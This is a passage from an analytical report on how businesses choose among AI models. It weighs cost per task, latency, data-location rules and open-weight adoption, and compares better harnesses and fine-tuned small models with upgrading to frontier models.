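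According to Cursor, building a web browser from scratch cost just over $10,000 with GPT-5.5 alone, and $1,339 with a combination of its own Composer model and Anthropic's Opus 4.8. Cursor benefits when customers mix models, because it sells Composer and its software works with every laboratory's models. Without a run that used only Opus, it is unclear how much of the saving came from Composer and how much from replacing GPT-5.5. The commentary doesn't compare the quality of the two browsers. It also covers only one project, and repeated runs of the same job commonly differ by a factor of two, though a gap of more than seven times is probably too big to be luck. Because the cheaper method still included a top-tier model, the result supports using such models sparingly rather than doing without them.

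*Thrift-maxxing puts OpenAI and Anthropic IPOs at risk* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic charged $50 for a million words, while the Chinese company DeepSeek charged 87 cents. Even if DeepSeek's model used four times as many tokens for the same job, it would be about 14 times cheaper. Some customers paid less than the list price. The chief executive of Pylon, a customer-support company, said that one AI supplier alone had given Pylon about $1.6 million in free tokens that year, and that he saw no loyalty among customers.

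*Nobody Wants Anthropic's Best AI Model Anymore* (Landymore, 2026) reports that spending on Anthropic's flagship model was levelling off by late August. Fortune reported that token prices at Anthropic and OpenAI had jumped when each launched a new top model, then drifted back. Ramp's chief economist thought this was because the mid-tier alternatives were "also really good", not because businesses were unwilling to pay high prices. The AI labs responded by cutting prices. OpenAI reduced the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%, which made it cheaper than some Chinese open-weight models.

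Companies that switched to cheaper models didn't necessarily spend less. *The Substitution Wave in AI* (Tunguz, 2026) names Harvey, Cursor, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase and the agent company Lindy as firms that replaced frontier models with cheaper ones and spent the savings on more tokens. If that is typical, companies that switched had more work for AI than they could afford at frontier prices. In deciding whether to pay for a better model, they would then weigh it against using a cheaper one to do more work, as well as against doing the same work for less money.

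### The case against rationing

In *Our AI agent experience*, Joe Mohen and Robert B. Cohen (2026) argue that companies should compare the cost of finished work with and without AI rather than limit employees' tokens. An agency quoted $60,000 to build a website for a company they had invested in. Three employees who had never built a website did it in three days with AI agents, for a few hundred dollars in tokens. Mohen and Cohen argue that a company can correct overspending the next quarter but may not catch up if it falls behind.

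The people reporting these savings run businesses connected with AI and chose their own examples. The few hundred dollars reported for the website also leaves out nine days of staff time, but at $40 an hour that adds only about $2,900, so the saving on a $60,000 website is still very large. The example supports letting people use AI, but not necessarily buying the best model, since a mid-tier one might have built the same site. It does show that the price gap between models matters little on work like this. If a top model added $300 to the cost of the site, it would only have to raise the chance of success by half a percentage point to justify the expense.

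Accenture's experience shows why firms limit AI spending anyway. In July, it advised clients against blanket cuts and noted that fewer than 10% of users and workflows usually account for the vast majority of the bill. In October, according to documents obtained by 404 Media, it began to pay centrally for only $29 of Claude use per employee per month and to charge the rest to projects. Some employees had been using $500 to $1,000 worth. Accenture denies having set a firm limit. Managers can still approve work they think is worth the money, so charging projects isn't quite rationing, and they probably know better than head office what a mistake would cost. Tanguy Catlin of McKinsey similarly told executives to find out where AI spending brings the highest returns before cutting it.

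A limit per employee also has little effect on ordinary users. Mohen and Cohen estimate that someone who asks 30 questions a day uses about $6 worth of tokens a month. Fable 5.2 costs four times as much per token as Sonnet 5.5. If that person moved to a model with four times the price and used the same number of tokens, the firm would spend an extra $18 a month. At $40 an hour, it would recover that if the better answers saved 27 minutes of work a month. For an employee whose agents use $1,000 worth of tokens a month, the same move would cost an extra $3,000 and would have to save 75 hours.

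## Speed, data control and other requirements

Cost per completed task helps a firm choose among models that could do a job. Some models are unsuitable at any price because they take too long to answer, they refuse part of the work, or the firm isn't allowed to send them its data. Any of these problems can rule out the most capable model.

### How long an answer takes

Time to first token, often called latency, is the delay between sending a request and receiving the first piece of output. Throughput is the number of tokens the model then produces each second. Total completion time runs from the request to the last token, and is roughly

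time to first token + (reasoning tokens + answer tokens) / throughput.

A model that reasons for 10,000 tokens before giving a 500-token answer produces 21 times as much text as one that gives an answer of the same length directly. The user sees nothing useful until the reasoning ends. For this reason, Artificial Analysis' *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology* defines a "time to first answer token", which includes the time spent reasoning.

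The table compares the speed of Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released in September 2026, with that of Haiku 4.5, a small model from October 2025. The times come from Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1 vs Claude 4.5 Haiku*.

| Model and setting | Wait until the answer starts | Time to finish a 500-token answer |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, max effort | 284 seconds | 292 seconds |
| Fable 5.1, high effort | 26 seconds | 35 seconds |
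| Fable 5.1, low effort | 6.7 seconds | 16 seconds |
| Haiku 4.5, with reasoning | 23 seconds | 28 seconds |
| Haiku 4.5, without reasoning | 0.6 seconds | 6.4 seconds |

How much a model reasons affects the wait for an answer more than its size does. Haiku with reasoning takes over three times as long to start its answer as Fable at low effort.

The current top model is also slow at full effort. According to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, in November the model took 232 seconds to start an answer and an average of 44 minutes to complete a task from the Intelligence Index. Even if Anthropic's fast mode cut the entire initial wait by its full factor of 2.5, the model would still take about 93 seconds to start an answer.

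### A telephone call and an overnight batch

Suppose two seconds of silence is enough to make callers to a support line begin to wonder whether they have been cut off, and turning speech into text and back takes half a second. The model then has a second and a half to start its reply. Of the settings in the table, only Haiku without reasoning is fast enough.

Throughput hardly matters for spoken responses. People speak at about 150 words a minute, or 3.3 tokens a second, and Fable produces more than 50 tokens a second, so once it starts responding, it generates text much faster than the text can be spoken.

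Fable may be closer to usable than the table suggests. In November, Artificial Analysis began timing the wait on every request instead of estimating it. It also lists Fable 5.1 at 2.27 seconds on low effort, just over the limit. But if the agent has to look up an order before it replies, it calls the model twice, which takes about 4.5 seconds with Fable and 1.3 with Haiku. The firm could cover some of the delay by having the agent say it is checking the order, as human agents do.

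Low effort also gives up some of the quality the firm is paying for. LeMagIT's *Claude Fable 5.2 est toujours plus performant…et encore très cher* (2026), a French trade article, judges Fable 5.2 worthwhile only at high effort. The loss was modest for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which scored 47 on the Intelligence Index at low effort and 53 at max. Haiku 4.5 without reasoning scored 15. A firm whose support line gets hard questions might therefore prefer a top model at low effort to an older small one. The newer Haiku 5.5 is a stronger competitor. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5* recommends the model for voice agents and live support but gives no response times.

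Invoices can be processed overnight. An office that handles 100,000 invoices a year receives about 400 each working day. Even if each one took 232 seconds, far longer than an invoice should need, a firm that ran ten at a time would finish in about two and a half hours. Anthropic's half-price rate for work that can wait also halves the price difference between its small and top models. A lawyer who will read a contract review the next day likewise loses nothing if it takes 44 minutes.

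### What buyers give up for speed

Demirer and colleagues estimate that when hosts on OpenRouter offer the same open-weight model, one with 10% higher latency than another handles about 3% fewer tokens. A stricter estimate, which follows each host over time, gives about 1%. Both effects are small compared with that of price, since a 10% price cut went with about 12% more tokens.

However, hosts of the same open-weight model often differ in latency by much more than 10%. In 14% of the daily observations, latency was over five times that of the fastest host. If the estimates hold over such a wide range, a host with five times the latency of another would lose 19% to 39% of its tokens. A firm that finds a model too slow may only need to switch hosts.

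Higher throughput had no clear effect on demand, perhaps because popular hosts become congested and slow down. But hosts with higher throughput charged more, which suggests some customers pay for it. As with price, some of the response to latency may come from OpenRouter's software rather than customers.

The estimates also don't measure how much capability a buyer would give up for speed, because every host in the comparison runs the same model. The research firm SemiAnalysis reports anecdotally that its staff were reluctant to move from Claude Opus 4.6 to the slightly better Opus 4.7 because the new model had no fast mode yet. Many of its engineers would accept slightly worse work for output 2.5 times faster, even at six times the price. They work alongside the model all day, so each delay interrupts them. An accounts office that runs its model overnight doesn't have that reason to pay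 for speed.

Two launches in 2025 suggest that many customers want fast models below the frontier. After Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash in February, total use on OpenRouter grew roughly in step with use of the new model. xAI's Grok Code Fast 1, released in August, caused the only unusual jump in total tokens among the major launches Demirer and colleagues examined. Use of Claude 4 Sonnet, perhaps the leading programming model at the time, stayed on its previous trend. xAI took market share from Anthropic and Google, but a company can lose share without losing use when the whole market grows.

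By contrast, new Claude Sonnet models mostly took usage from their predecessors. The fast models seem to have attracted work that customers weren't already giving to other models on OpenRouter. Some of it may have come from other platforms, though, and the comparisons cover only about 20 days on each side of a launch. Both models were also cheap or free, so it is unclear how much of their success came from speed. Gemini 2.0 Flash's share had fallen to a negligible level by December 2025.

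### Where the data may go

A firm may also face limits on who can process its data, and where. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation generally lets a firm send personal data outside the European Economic Area only if the European Commission considers the destination's data protection adequate, or if the firm uses approved safeguards, such as standard contract terms. Contracts can be stricter. For example, a bank may have promised a client that the client's records will never leave the country.

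Such rules exclude a top model only if nobody offers it in a permitted place. Most closed models have a single provider, so the customer depends on where that company runs its computers. Anthropic's customers have more choice. In 2025, for example, Google offered Claude Sonnet 4 through a European version of its service at the same price as elsewhere, according to Nagle and Yue. Anthropic's 10% surcharge for processing in the United States would add less than 3 cents to the 28-cent contract review. Meeting a location rule can therefore cost very little where the model is available.

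Data retention, or how long a provider keeps what customers send, is a separate problem. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified tests on Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic's retention requirement would have exposed its private questions, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*. A law firm with confidential files might reject Fable 5 for the same reason. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* lists "no data retention" as a feature of Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's second-tier model, so such a firm could have used that instead.

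Fable 5 also refused 9% of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. In some evaluations, the older Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable refused, and Fable still ranked at or near the top. Its ranking dropped significantly when evaluators counted refusals as failures. Processing invoices would rarely trigger a refusal, but in fields where refusals are common, a lower-ranked model may complete more of a firm's work.

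An open-weight model avoids most of these restrictions, because a firm can run it in any country or on its own machines. The firm gives up some capability, though perhaps not for long. Nagle and Yue found that open models took an average of 27 weeks to match the best closed model on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, in the first half of 2024, and 13 weeks a year later. By this measure, a company that can't use closed models still benefits from frontier progress after a few months.

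### Why open-weight models remain a minority

Given their low prices and the control they offer over data, one might expect open-weight models to dominate routine work, but they don't.

Demirer and colleagues' more detailed figures show the open-weight share of OpenRouter's tokens rising from about 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August, then falling back to 25% by December. They attribute the fall to closed models from xAI such as Grok Code Fast 1. Their introduction puts the share consistently below 30%, which is wrong for the middle of the year.

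Nagle and Yue found that the share ranged from 15% to 30% between May and September and averaged 21%, which conflicts with the August peak. The two teams may have classified models or counted free requests differently. Both found that closed models kept most of the market. Open models brought in about 4% of revenue in Nagle and Yue's data.

Business use of open-weight models may be lower still. A reader's comment on *Tokens Aren't Fungible*, a post by the blogger whoisnnamdi, cites an OpenRouter figure that role-play makes up 52% of open-weight use.

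Nagle and Yue estimated what customers could have saved by switching to open models during 14 weeks in the summer of 2025. For every closed model in each week, they looked for an open one that scored higher on a benchmark and cost less. When they found one, they recalculated the bill as if all the closed model's users had switched. For example, Qwen 235B scored 75% on GPQA at 18 cents per million tokens, while the far more popular GPT-4.1 scored 67% at $2.

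Spending fell by 57% to 80%, depending on the benchmark and on how Nagle and Yue chose the replacement. They applied the median of 70.6% to an estimated $35.1 billion market for 2025, which gave savings of $24.8 billion. Other estimates of the market and the saving gave a range of $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion.

These totals assume that the whole market resembles OpenRouter, which handles less than 1% of it. They also assume that a higher benchmark score means a better model for the job and that switching is free. Both models are assumed to use the same number of tokens, though open-weight models tend to use more. The main calculation uses the cheapest host, which may be slow, although the results hold up at the median host's price. Nagle is affiliated with the Linux Foundation, which promotes open-source software.

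Nagle and Yue treat the unrealised savings as a measure of everything else customers care about, but they don't test which explanation is right. The main candidates are:

- **Qualities that benchmarks miss.** A closed model may follow instructions more reliably or invent fewer facts than an open one with the same score. Many customers kept using Claude 3.7 Sonnet after Claude 4 Sonnet came out at nearly the same price, so they apparently saw differences that the scores didn't show.
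- **Data security and supplier nationality.** Most of the open models that beat closed ones on both score and price were Chinese. Some buyers wrongly believe that using a Chinese model always sends their data to China, even when an American company hosts it. A buyer may still worry about how a foreign developer trained the model, and a ban on Chinese models would remove most of the cheaper alternatives.
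- **Support.** An established supplier offers someone to call, and perhaps to sue, when something goes wrong. A small host may not.
- **Habit and the cost of switching.** Companies may stay with a familiar brand, or may have spent months adapting their instructions to one model's behaviour.

Inattention can't explain everything, because many customers moved from Claude 3.5 to 3.7 within days. They may have found it easier to stay within one family of models, where their existing instructions were more likely to work. This suggests that switching costs or trust in the supplier also matter. Switching models is technically trivial on OpenRouter, but a firm still has to test whether the new model handles its invoices or customer questions. Nagle and Yue also note that some customers could have saved money by moving to newer, cheaper closed models, so part of the $24.8 billion is unrelated to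 whether a model is open or closed.

The security explanation is weaker than it seems, because a firm that runs an open model on its own machines doesn't have to send its data to anyone. OpenRouter's records leave out those firms, so they understate open models' share of use. They also leave out security-conscious companies that deal directly with Anthropic or OpenAI, which overstates that share.

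Open-weight models had a 36% share on Vercel's gateway in July 2026, compared with 25% on OpenRouter the previous December. The two companies have different customers, so this doesn't prove that the share has grown, but growth would fit the wider turn to cheaper models that summer. Harvey uses the Chinese model GLM-5.2 for everyday legal work, so neither a Chinese supplier nor sensitive work rules out an open-weight model for every firm.

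## Customisation compared with upgrading

When a model isn't good enough for a job, a firm can buy a better one or adapt the one it has. If adapting usually brings the larger gain, many firms can do without a frontier model even where mid-tier models fall short.

### The invoice tests

Rui Yang Teo and a co-author at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built a system of agents to investigate errors in supplier invoices. They worked with a company that processes over $75 billion in invoices a year. The agents resolve what they can and pass the rest to a person. Teo describes the tests in the World Economic Forum's *Why the most advanced AI models are not always the best choice* (2026). The researchers ran four combinations of models on the same 44 invoices. The most capable and expensive combination came last, resolving 91% without human help, compared with 95% for a budget combination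 and 100% for a mid-tier one.

Every failure occurred in the check for duplicate invoices, where the agent had to weigh five competing rules. The top model reasoned at length and gave uncertain answers on borderline matches that a more constrained model flagged. A written order of priority for the rules might have fixed this without switching models.

The premium combination failed on only four invoices. If the two combinations were equally good, four disagreements would still all favour the same one about one time in eight. The test is therefore weak evidence that expensive models are worse at this work, but better evidence that the company had no reason to pay for them, since the mid-tier combination left no errors. The type of failure also matters, because a clerk can resolve a doubtful match in a few minutes, while a missed duplicate means paying a supplier twice. Teo's article doesn't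 estimate the cost of either.

Another combination kept the premium reasoning model but used a cheaper model to read the documents. It needed about 68% more computation per invoice because the agent had to clean up messy text first. Adding a supervisor agent that could send work back for another attempt made the system slower but no more accurate.

These results cover one system at one company, and Teo notes that the test invoices contained clearly defined errors. The company has harder problems than these. One regional division processes 97% of its invoices without human intervention, but another processes only 67% because of suppliers with several bank accounts, inconsistent tax treatment and credit notes that existing systems can't handle. A better model might help with some of these problems, but the 44 invoices can't show whether it would.

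### Four ways to adapt a model

Suppose a customer asks a shop whether she can return opened headphones after five weeks. No general model, however capable, comes with the shop's returns policy or the date her order arrived.

Retrieval gives the model the relevant policy when a question comes in, but doesn't change how well the model reasons. Software splits the company's documents into passages and turns each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then finds the passages closest in meaning to the question and adds them to the request. Fin, a customer-support agent from the software company Intercom, uses one model to find candidate passages, another to rank them and a third to write the answer. Adding 3,000 tokens of passages to a request costs 0.03 cents on Claude Haiku 5.5 and 2.4 cents on Fable 5.2. Keeping the documents correct is the larger expense, because an agent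 that finds two versions of the returns policy may quote the wrong one.

Fine-tuning changes the model itself. The firm collects past questions with good replies, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make such replies more likely. Full fine-tuning adjusts every parameter, while a cheaper method called LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small add-on. Reinforcement learning doesn't need example replies, because the model attempts each task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. For refunds, the program might check that the model verified the customer's identity and paid the right amount.

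Fine-tuning works well for tone, format and repeated judgements, such as when to hand a customer over to a member of staff. It is a poor way to teach a model a returns policy, since the firm would have to retrain the model whenever the policy changed. Most of the cost of fine-tuning a small model is usually staff time spent collecting examples or building a reliable scorer.

In distillation, a stronger model supplies the examples. The firm might run Fable on 20,000 past questions, discard the bad replies and fine-tune a small model on the rest. At 3,000 input tokens and 300 output tokens per reply, using Fable would cost $720. A firm can also distil just one part of an agent. *TabAgent* (2026) describes a cheap classifier that learns from an agent's records which tools the agent chose for which requests. For one set of customer-service tests, the training data were 416 recorded conversations,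 most of them from an agent running on GPT-5.2. Distillation still requires access to a stronger model, and the small model can learn that model's mistakes.

A better harness moves work out of the model. In the headphones example, it could look up the order, count the days since delivery in ordinary code, offer the model only the three tools it needs and block any large refund until a manager approves it. This takes engineering time, and the harness can't help the model understand a muddled complaint.

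### Changing the harness and keeping the model

In *The Harness Effect*, Ali, Novik and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of a new harness by running 22 business tasks on the same six models, first with an older harness and then with the new one. They kept the instructions, prices and judging models fixed.

| Average across six models | Old harness | New harness |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per task | 21 cents | 12 cents |
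| Tokens per task | 14,200 | 8,800 |
| Median time | 48 seconds | 27 seconds |
| Quality score | 0.78 | 0.81 |

The cost fell by 41%, and by at least a third for every model. Ali and colleagues treat the quality scores as equal because there were only 22 tasks.

If each turn of a task adds 1,000 tokens and the harness resends the whole history every time, a 20-turn task resends 190,000 tokens. The new harness replaces older turns with a structured summary, saves long outputs to files and stops a model that makes the same failing request three times. It also keeps the start of every request identical so the provider can reuse cached text. The study's cost formula uses a single price for input tokens, so it seems to leave out any savings from caching.

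Ali and colleagues say the harness affected cost more than the choice of model did, since switching from the most expensive of the six models to the cheapest saved only 36%. But the six models had similar costs, between 16 and 25 cents per task with the old harness. Haiku and Fable are much further apart in price, so a firm choosing between those two could easily save more by changing models.

The new harness also made the choice of model matter more for quality. Claude Sonnet 4.6's average score across eight kinds of work rose from 0.785 to 0.858, while that of the open-weight Qwen 3.6 fell from 0.710 to 0.679. The gap between the best and worst models grew from 8 points to 19. On a multi-step research task, the cost fell by 46%, but the score dropped from 0.80 to 0.60, mainly because of the smaller models.

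All the authors work for Writer, which sells the new harness and makes one of the six models. The old harness, which they ran only once, was Writer's own earlier product, so the 41% saving depends partly on how wasteful that product was. A firm with a well-designed harness should expect a smaller saving.

Weaker models can improve a great deal when the harness is designed around their failures. In *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had a frontier model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, repeatedly read records of a small model's failed attempts, rewrite the harness and test the result. For a budget-approval task, Gemini wrote out a fixed plan, removed unnecessary tools and added a check that stopped the small model from sending the same message twice. The table shows the results for Gemma 4 26B, the best of three small models, on four of the seven tasks.

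| | Gemini 3.1 Pro, generic harness | Gemma 4, generic harness | Gemma 4, adapted harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget approval | 97.3% | 75.0% | 98.3% |
| Anomaly detection | 98.9% | 5.0% | 99.4% |
| Code refactoring | 86.1% | 32.2% | 65.0% |
| Website management | 76.7% | 1.1% | 45.6% |
| Average of all seven tasks | 89.7% | 31.4% | 80.2% |
| Average cost per task | $1.74 | 4 cents | 7 cents |

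On average, the adapted small model saves $1.66 a task but fails on 9.5 more tasks per hundred, so it is worth using only if a mistake costs less than about $17.50. For budget approval, it was cheaper and slightly more accurate than Gemini.

Adaptation worked best on repetitive jobs. When Yang and colleagues mixed more kinds of workflow into a task, accuracy with adapted harnesses fell from 89.1% to 68.0%. The model also had to be reasonably capable to begin with. Ministral 3 8B averaged only 25% after adaptation.

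The comparison somewhat favours the small models, because the researchers did not adapt a harness for Gemini. Each search for a better harness cost $20, and the researchers ran three for each task and model. At the average saving, a firm would recover that $60 after about 36 tasks, though it would also have to prepare test cases with known answers. Results were worse when the researchers used a cheaper model to redesign the harness, so a firm may need a frontier model briefly to set up a system that then runs on a small one.

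Replacing one general-purpose harness with another does much less for accuracy. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in three coding harnesses on real software problems, then repeated many of the runs unchanged. On the 45 hardest problems, switching harnesses changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, the same as rerunning the original harness. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 to 38 of the 45 in each harness, while Qwen3.6-35B solved 10 to 15.

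There were exceptions, but they depended on the model. The OpenCode harness trailed the other two by 8 to 9 points with one model and led one of them by 14 points with another model. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026), which covers 66 pairings of model and harness, likewise found that the best harness depends on both the model and the task. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) found that even a bare-bones harness was about as accurate as Claude Code and Codex, but that the harnesses differed significantly in cost. So for a firm with a capable model, switching to a different standard harness will mostly affect cost. The large gains in accuracy came from fitting the harness to one repetitive job and one weak model.

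### Small tuned models against frontier models

The most useful comparison for customer support comes from Dialpad, which sells business calling software. Laskar, Fu and TN (2026), in *Can One Adapted Model Do It All?*, fine-tuned 13 open-weight models on eight customer-support datasets. Four of the datasets came from Dialpad's own calls and covered four tasks: listing follow-up actions, summarising meetings, classifying a call's purpose, and classifying its outcome. The scores below are averages across those tasks for models trained on all four at once.

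| Model | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 19.6 | 60.4 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 44.7 | 67.5 |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion parameters | 48.9 | 69.6 |

Tuning the smallest model added 41 points, while switching to an untuned model 13 times its size added 25. When both were tuned, the larger model scored only 7 points higher. The tuned 9-billion-parameter model also beat the closed models in the comparison, none of which had been tuned.

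Part of this advantage comes from fitting the model to Dialpad's conventions. Tuning raised the 9-billion-parameter model's score on call outcomes from 49.8% to 85.7%. An untuned model has to guess how the company distinguishes one outcome from another, and a more capable model may not guess much better. For written answers, the scores in the table measure how many words match a reference answer, so a model scores higher if it copies the house style.

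Better instructions might bring some of the same gains for less effort. In *Simplicity is Enough* (2026), automatically improved prompts alone raised the same 9-billion-parameter model's score from 46% to between 87% and 94% on a task about claim histories, and from 63% to about 88% on product questions. A firm should probably try improving its prompts before training a model.

Tuning can also make a model worse. The 9-billion-parameter model's score on answering questions from help articles fell from 47.8 to 38.7. It had only 200 training examples, all simulated, whereas experts wrote the test questions. When Laskar and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on four tasks one after another, its accuracy at recognising what a customer wanted fell from 99.5% to 25.9%, because the later training overwrote the earlier. Training on all the tasks together avoided most of this loss, but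 it means a firm adding a new skill may have to retrain the model on the old ones as well.

High overall accuracy can hide a serious fault. *Domain-Adapted Small Language Models with Hybrid Post-Processing* (2026) describes a tuned 8-billion-parameter model that evaluates transcripts for 46% to 76% less than commercial models cost. Its pass-or-fail decisions were right 90.6% of the time, but only because it passed all 53 test cases. It missed all of the cases that should have failed, about five, so its decisions would be of little use to a quality-control department.

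Claims that a small tuned model beats "the frontier" also depend on which models it is compared with. *Reading Anxiety or Reading the Label?* (2026) compared models at detecting anxiety in social-media posts. A tuned model with 3 billion parameters scored 0.812, just above GPT-5.6 Luna (0.806) and below Claude Sonnet 5 (0.846), neither of which was its maker's best model.

Stronger models seem to need tuning less. *Optimizing Small Language Models for NL2SQL via Chain-of-Thought Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that tuning raised a small Qwen model's accuracy at turning questions into database queries from 36% to about 55%, but was largely unnecessary and potentially harmful for Gemini 2.5. Even after tuning, the small model got nearly half the queries wrong, so a firm that needed correct reports would still have had to upgrade.

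Reinforcement learning can still improve a fairly strong model. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) trained an open-weight model with 120 billion parameters on one dataset at a time, using datasets from Surge AI, which sells such data. Training on single requests with complicated constraints raised the model's score on a test of longer conversations by 8.3 points, so the skill carried over to a different kind of task. *Salesforce Koa* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on a company's own kind of task also helped another Nemotron model fill in requests to business software correctly.

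### Companies that trained their own

In spring 2026, Intercom replaced Anthropic's Sonnet 4.0 with its own model, Apex 1.0, to write Fin's answers. According to figures Intercom gave VentureBeat, Apex resolved 73.1% of customers' issues without a person, compared with 71.1% for both GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Intercom's *Announcing Fin Apex* adds that the model is faster and far cheaper than the alternatives, and that one large gaming customer's resolution rate rose from 68% to 75% overnight.

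Fin handles over two million conversations a week, so a gain of two percentage points resolves 40,000 more of them. Few firms have that volume. Suppose a firm spends $50,000 on preparing data, training and testing a small model that matches Fable but costs as little to run as Haiku. At 3,000 input tokens and 300 output tokens a reply, the firm saves about 3.6 cents per reply compared with using Fable, and recovers the $50,000 after 1.4 million replies. That would take less than a week at Fin's volume, but almost 12 years for a firm with 10,000 questions a month. If the smaller firm's model also resolved two percentage points more issues, and each extra resolution saved $5 of staff time, recovering the money would still take about three years, and much better models would be on sale by then.

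Intercom also has a 60-person AI group and billions of records of customer conversations. A typical firm would do better to buy a product like Fin than to copy it.

Intercom, citing Clayton Christensen's theory of disruption, argues that general models now "over-serve" customer service. The models may well have more general intelligence than the job requires, but Intercom's customers still gained from a higher resolution rate, so support quality has room for useful improvement.

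Cursor built its Composer 2 model from Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model. Rush explains in *A technical report on Composer 2* that Cursor trained Kimi further on a code-heavy mix of data, then used reinforcement learning in a close imitation of its own product. On Cursor's own benchmark, Composer 2 scored 61.3, between Claude Opus 4.6 at 58.2 and GPT-5.4 at 63.9, according to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026). There is some outside evidence for its successor, Composer 2.5. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that it came third on Artificial Analysis's index of coding agents.

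Cursor had another reason to train a model. It buys from Anthropic and OpenAI while competing with their coding products, so it needed an alternative to them even if its own model was no better. An accounts office doesn't compete with its AI suppliers, so this reason doesn't apply to it. Cursor also kept using frontier models, and its low-cost browser project combined Composer with Anthropic's Opus 4.8.

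### When the next general model catches up

Bloomberg, the financial data company, is the usual example cited against specialised models. In March 2023 it announced BloombergGPT, a 50-billion-parameter model it had trained from scratch on data that was about half financial text. OpenAI released GPT-4 the same month. Later that year, researchers at Queen's University in Canada and J.P. Morgan found that GPT-4 did better on most of the financial tasks they compared, although OpenAI hadn't built it for finance.

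General models have become much better at office work since then. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) gives results for 690 workplace tasks, such as sending an email to the right person. The best agent of 2024 completed 43% of them, and Claude Fable 5 completed 97.7% in 2026. A firm that had spent 2024 tuning a model from 43% to, say, 70% would have been better off waiting, unless two years of better results were worth the expense. Qwen3.5 also does better than GPT-4 did, at about a hundredth of the cost, so the firm wouldn't need the newest frontier model to beat its tuned one.

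In a similar case from legal work, lawyers preferred the output of Harvey's custom case-law model to GPT-4's 97% of the time, according to a survey cited in *The Case for Specialized AI* (Chen and Burch, 2026). GPT-4 is long obsolete, and Harvey has since turned to general models such as GLM-5.2. Chen and Burch write for Contrary, an investment firm that backs technology companies.

Intercom's history provides evidence for both upgrading and customisation. In 2024, the company tested models on millions of answers and moved Fin from OpenAI's models to Claude. The new version resolved 51% of issues on average, according to Fortune (2024). By 2026, Fin resolved about 71% with general models, and Apex, Intercom's specialised model, added two points. The mix of customers had probably changed by then, and Intercom had improved the rest of Fin. Even so, Apex seems to have contributed only a small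 part of the total rise.

Apex has kept pace so far. Version 2.0 resolves 8.6% more issues than the first version. A related model for multi-step problems resolves 15% more than Claude Sonnet 5, which was the best frontier model Intercom tested for this work, according to Fin's product page. Anthropic sells more capable models than Sonnet, but the page has no results for them.

Unlike Bloomberg, Intercom and Cursor start from a model someone else has trained, so they can benefit from general progress by repeating their own training on a better base model, as long as someone keeps publishing good ones. Intercom credits part of the gain in Apex 2.0 to a stronger base model. Companies that do this have to pay for the training each time, though, while a firm that uses a general model gets the improvement from its supplier.

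### What survives a change of model

A firm can keep most of its preparation when it switches models. Cleaned-up policy documents are useful to any model that can read them, and so are connections to the order system and records of how staff resolved past complaints.

A private set of test cases may be the most valuable of these, because a business can use it to check whether an upgrade is worth buying. Intercom had already built its tests when GPT-4 arrived, and they showed that the model was good enough for Intercom to launch Fin, according to a customer story from OpenAI. Later tests showed that GPT-4.1 could handle tasks such as refunds without the reasoning model Intercom had planned to use, at a 20% lower cost than GPT-4o.

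Tests have to be large enough to detect differences in performance. In Liu and Han's comparisons, tests with 45 tasks detected a difference of a dozen points only about half the time, while tests with 445 tasks detected a difference of five points four times out of five. A support department could fairly easily collect several hundred old questions to use as a test.

Tuned parameters usually can't be transferred to a new model, because they fit only the model the firm trained. They may not even work well in a new harness. Liu and Han cite research in which models tuned on records from one harness lost up to 29 points when run in another. The firm can reuse its training examples, but it has to pay for the training and testing again.

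Prompts and harnesses carry over only partly from one model to another. A rule that blocks large refunds works with any model, but many adjustments compensate for one model's weaknesses. Yang and colleagues found that one small model had trouble editing files while another sometimes wrote its requests in the wrong format, and they concluded that a firm would need to repeat the adaptation for each new small model. A better model may make some of those fixes unnecessary.

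### Nadella's case for learning loops

Microsoft's chief executive made the best-known argument for customisation in June 2026. In *A frontier without an ecosystem is not stable*, Nadella (2026) writes that the real opportunity is in building a "learning loop" on top of models, "not in picking the best model". In this loop, a firm tests models privately against the results it cares about, trains them on records of its own work and makes its accumulated knowledge searchable. As its work improves, it has better material for the next round. Nadella calls the AI capability a firm builds and owns its "token capital". He fears that if firms don't build their own, a few models will absorb every industry's expertise and take most of the profit.

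Nadella sensibly suggests checking whether a firm could replace its general model without losing the expertise it has built up. By that standard, documents and tests are good investments, and a tuned model on its own is a poor one. Good private tests also give a firm a reason to follow the frontier, because it can use them to tell quickly when a new model would help.

The evidence doesn't fully support his claim that early builders will have an advantage that is hard to copy, whatever new models can do. BloombergGPT was trained on decades of financial documents, and a general model still overtook it. The advantage is more believable for companies like Intercom, which handle millions of cases a week and can measure whether each one ended well. A firm with a few hundred contracts a year has much less data to learn from.

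Microsoft would profit if businesses took this advice. The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella warns of "a small number of AI systems"* points out that Microsoft's models lag behind competitors' and that the company is trying to keep businesses tied to its Azure cloud and its tools. In an interview that Bersin cites, Nadella said Microsoft designs its models to cost a tenth as much as frontier ones. Redmond Channel Partner (2026) adds that Microsoft wants the industry to centre on the layer where it is strong, including identity, security and data governance.

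Sofi argues in ProMarket that companies also need to be able to move between cloud providers. A firm could pass Nadella's test by switching easily from Claude to GPT, but still find its documents, test cases and training records too expensive to move out of Azure.

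## How quickly older models are replaced

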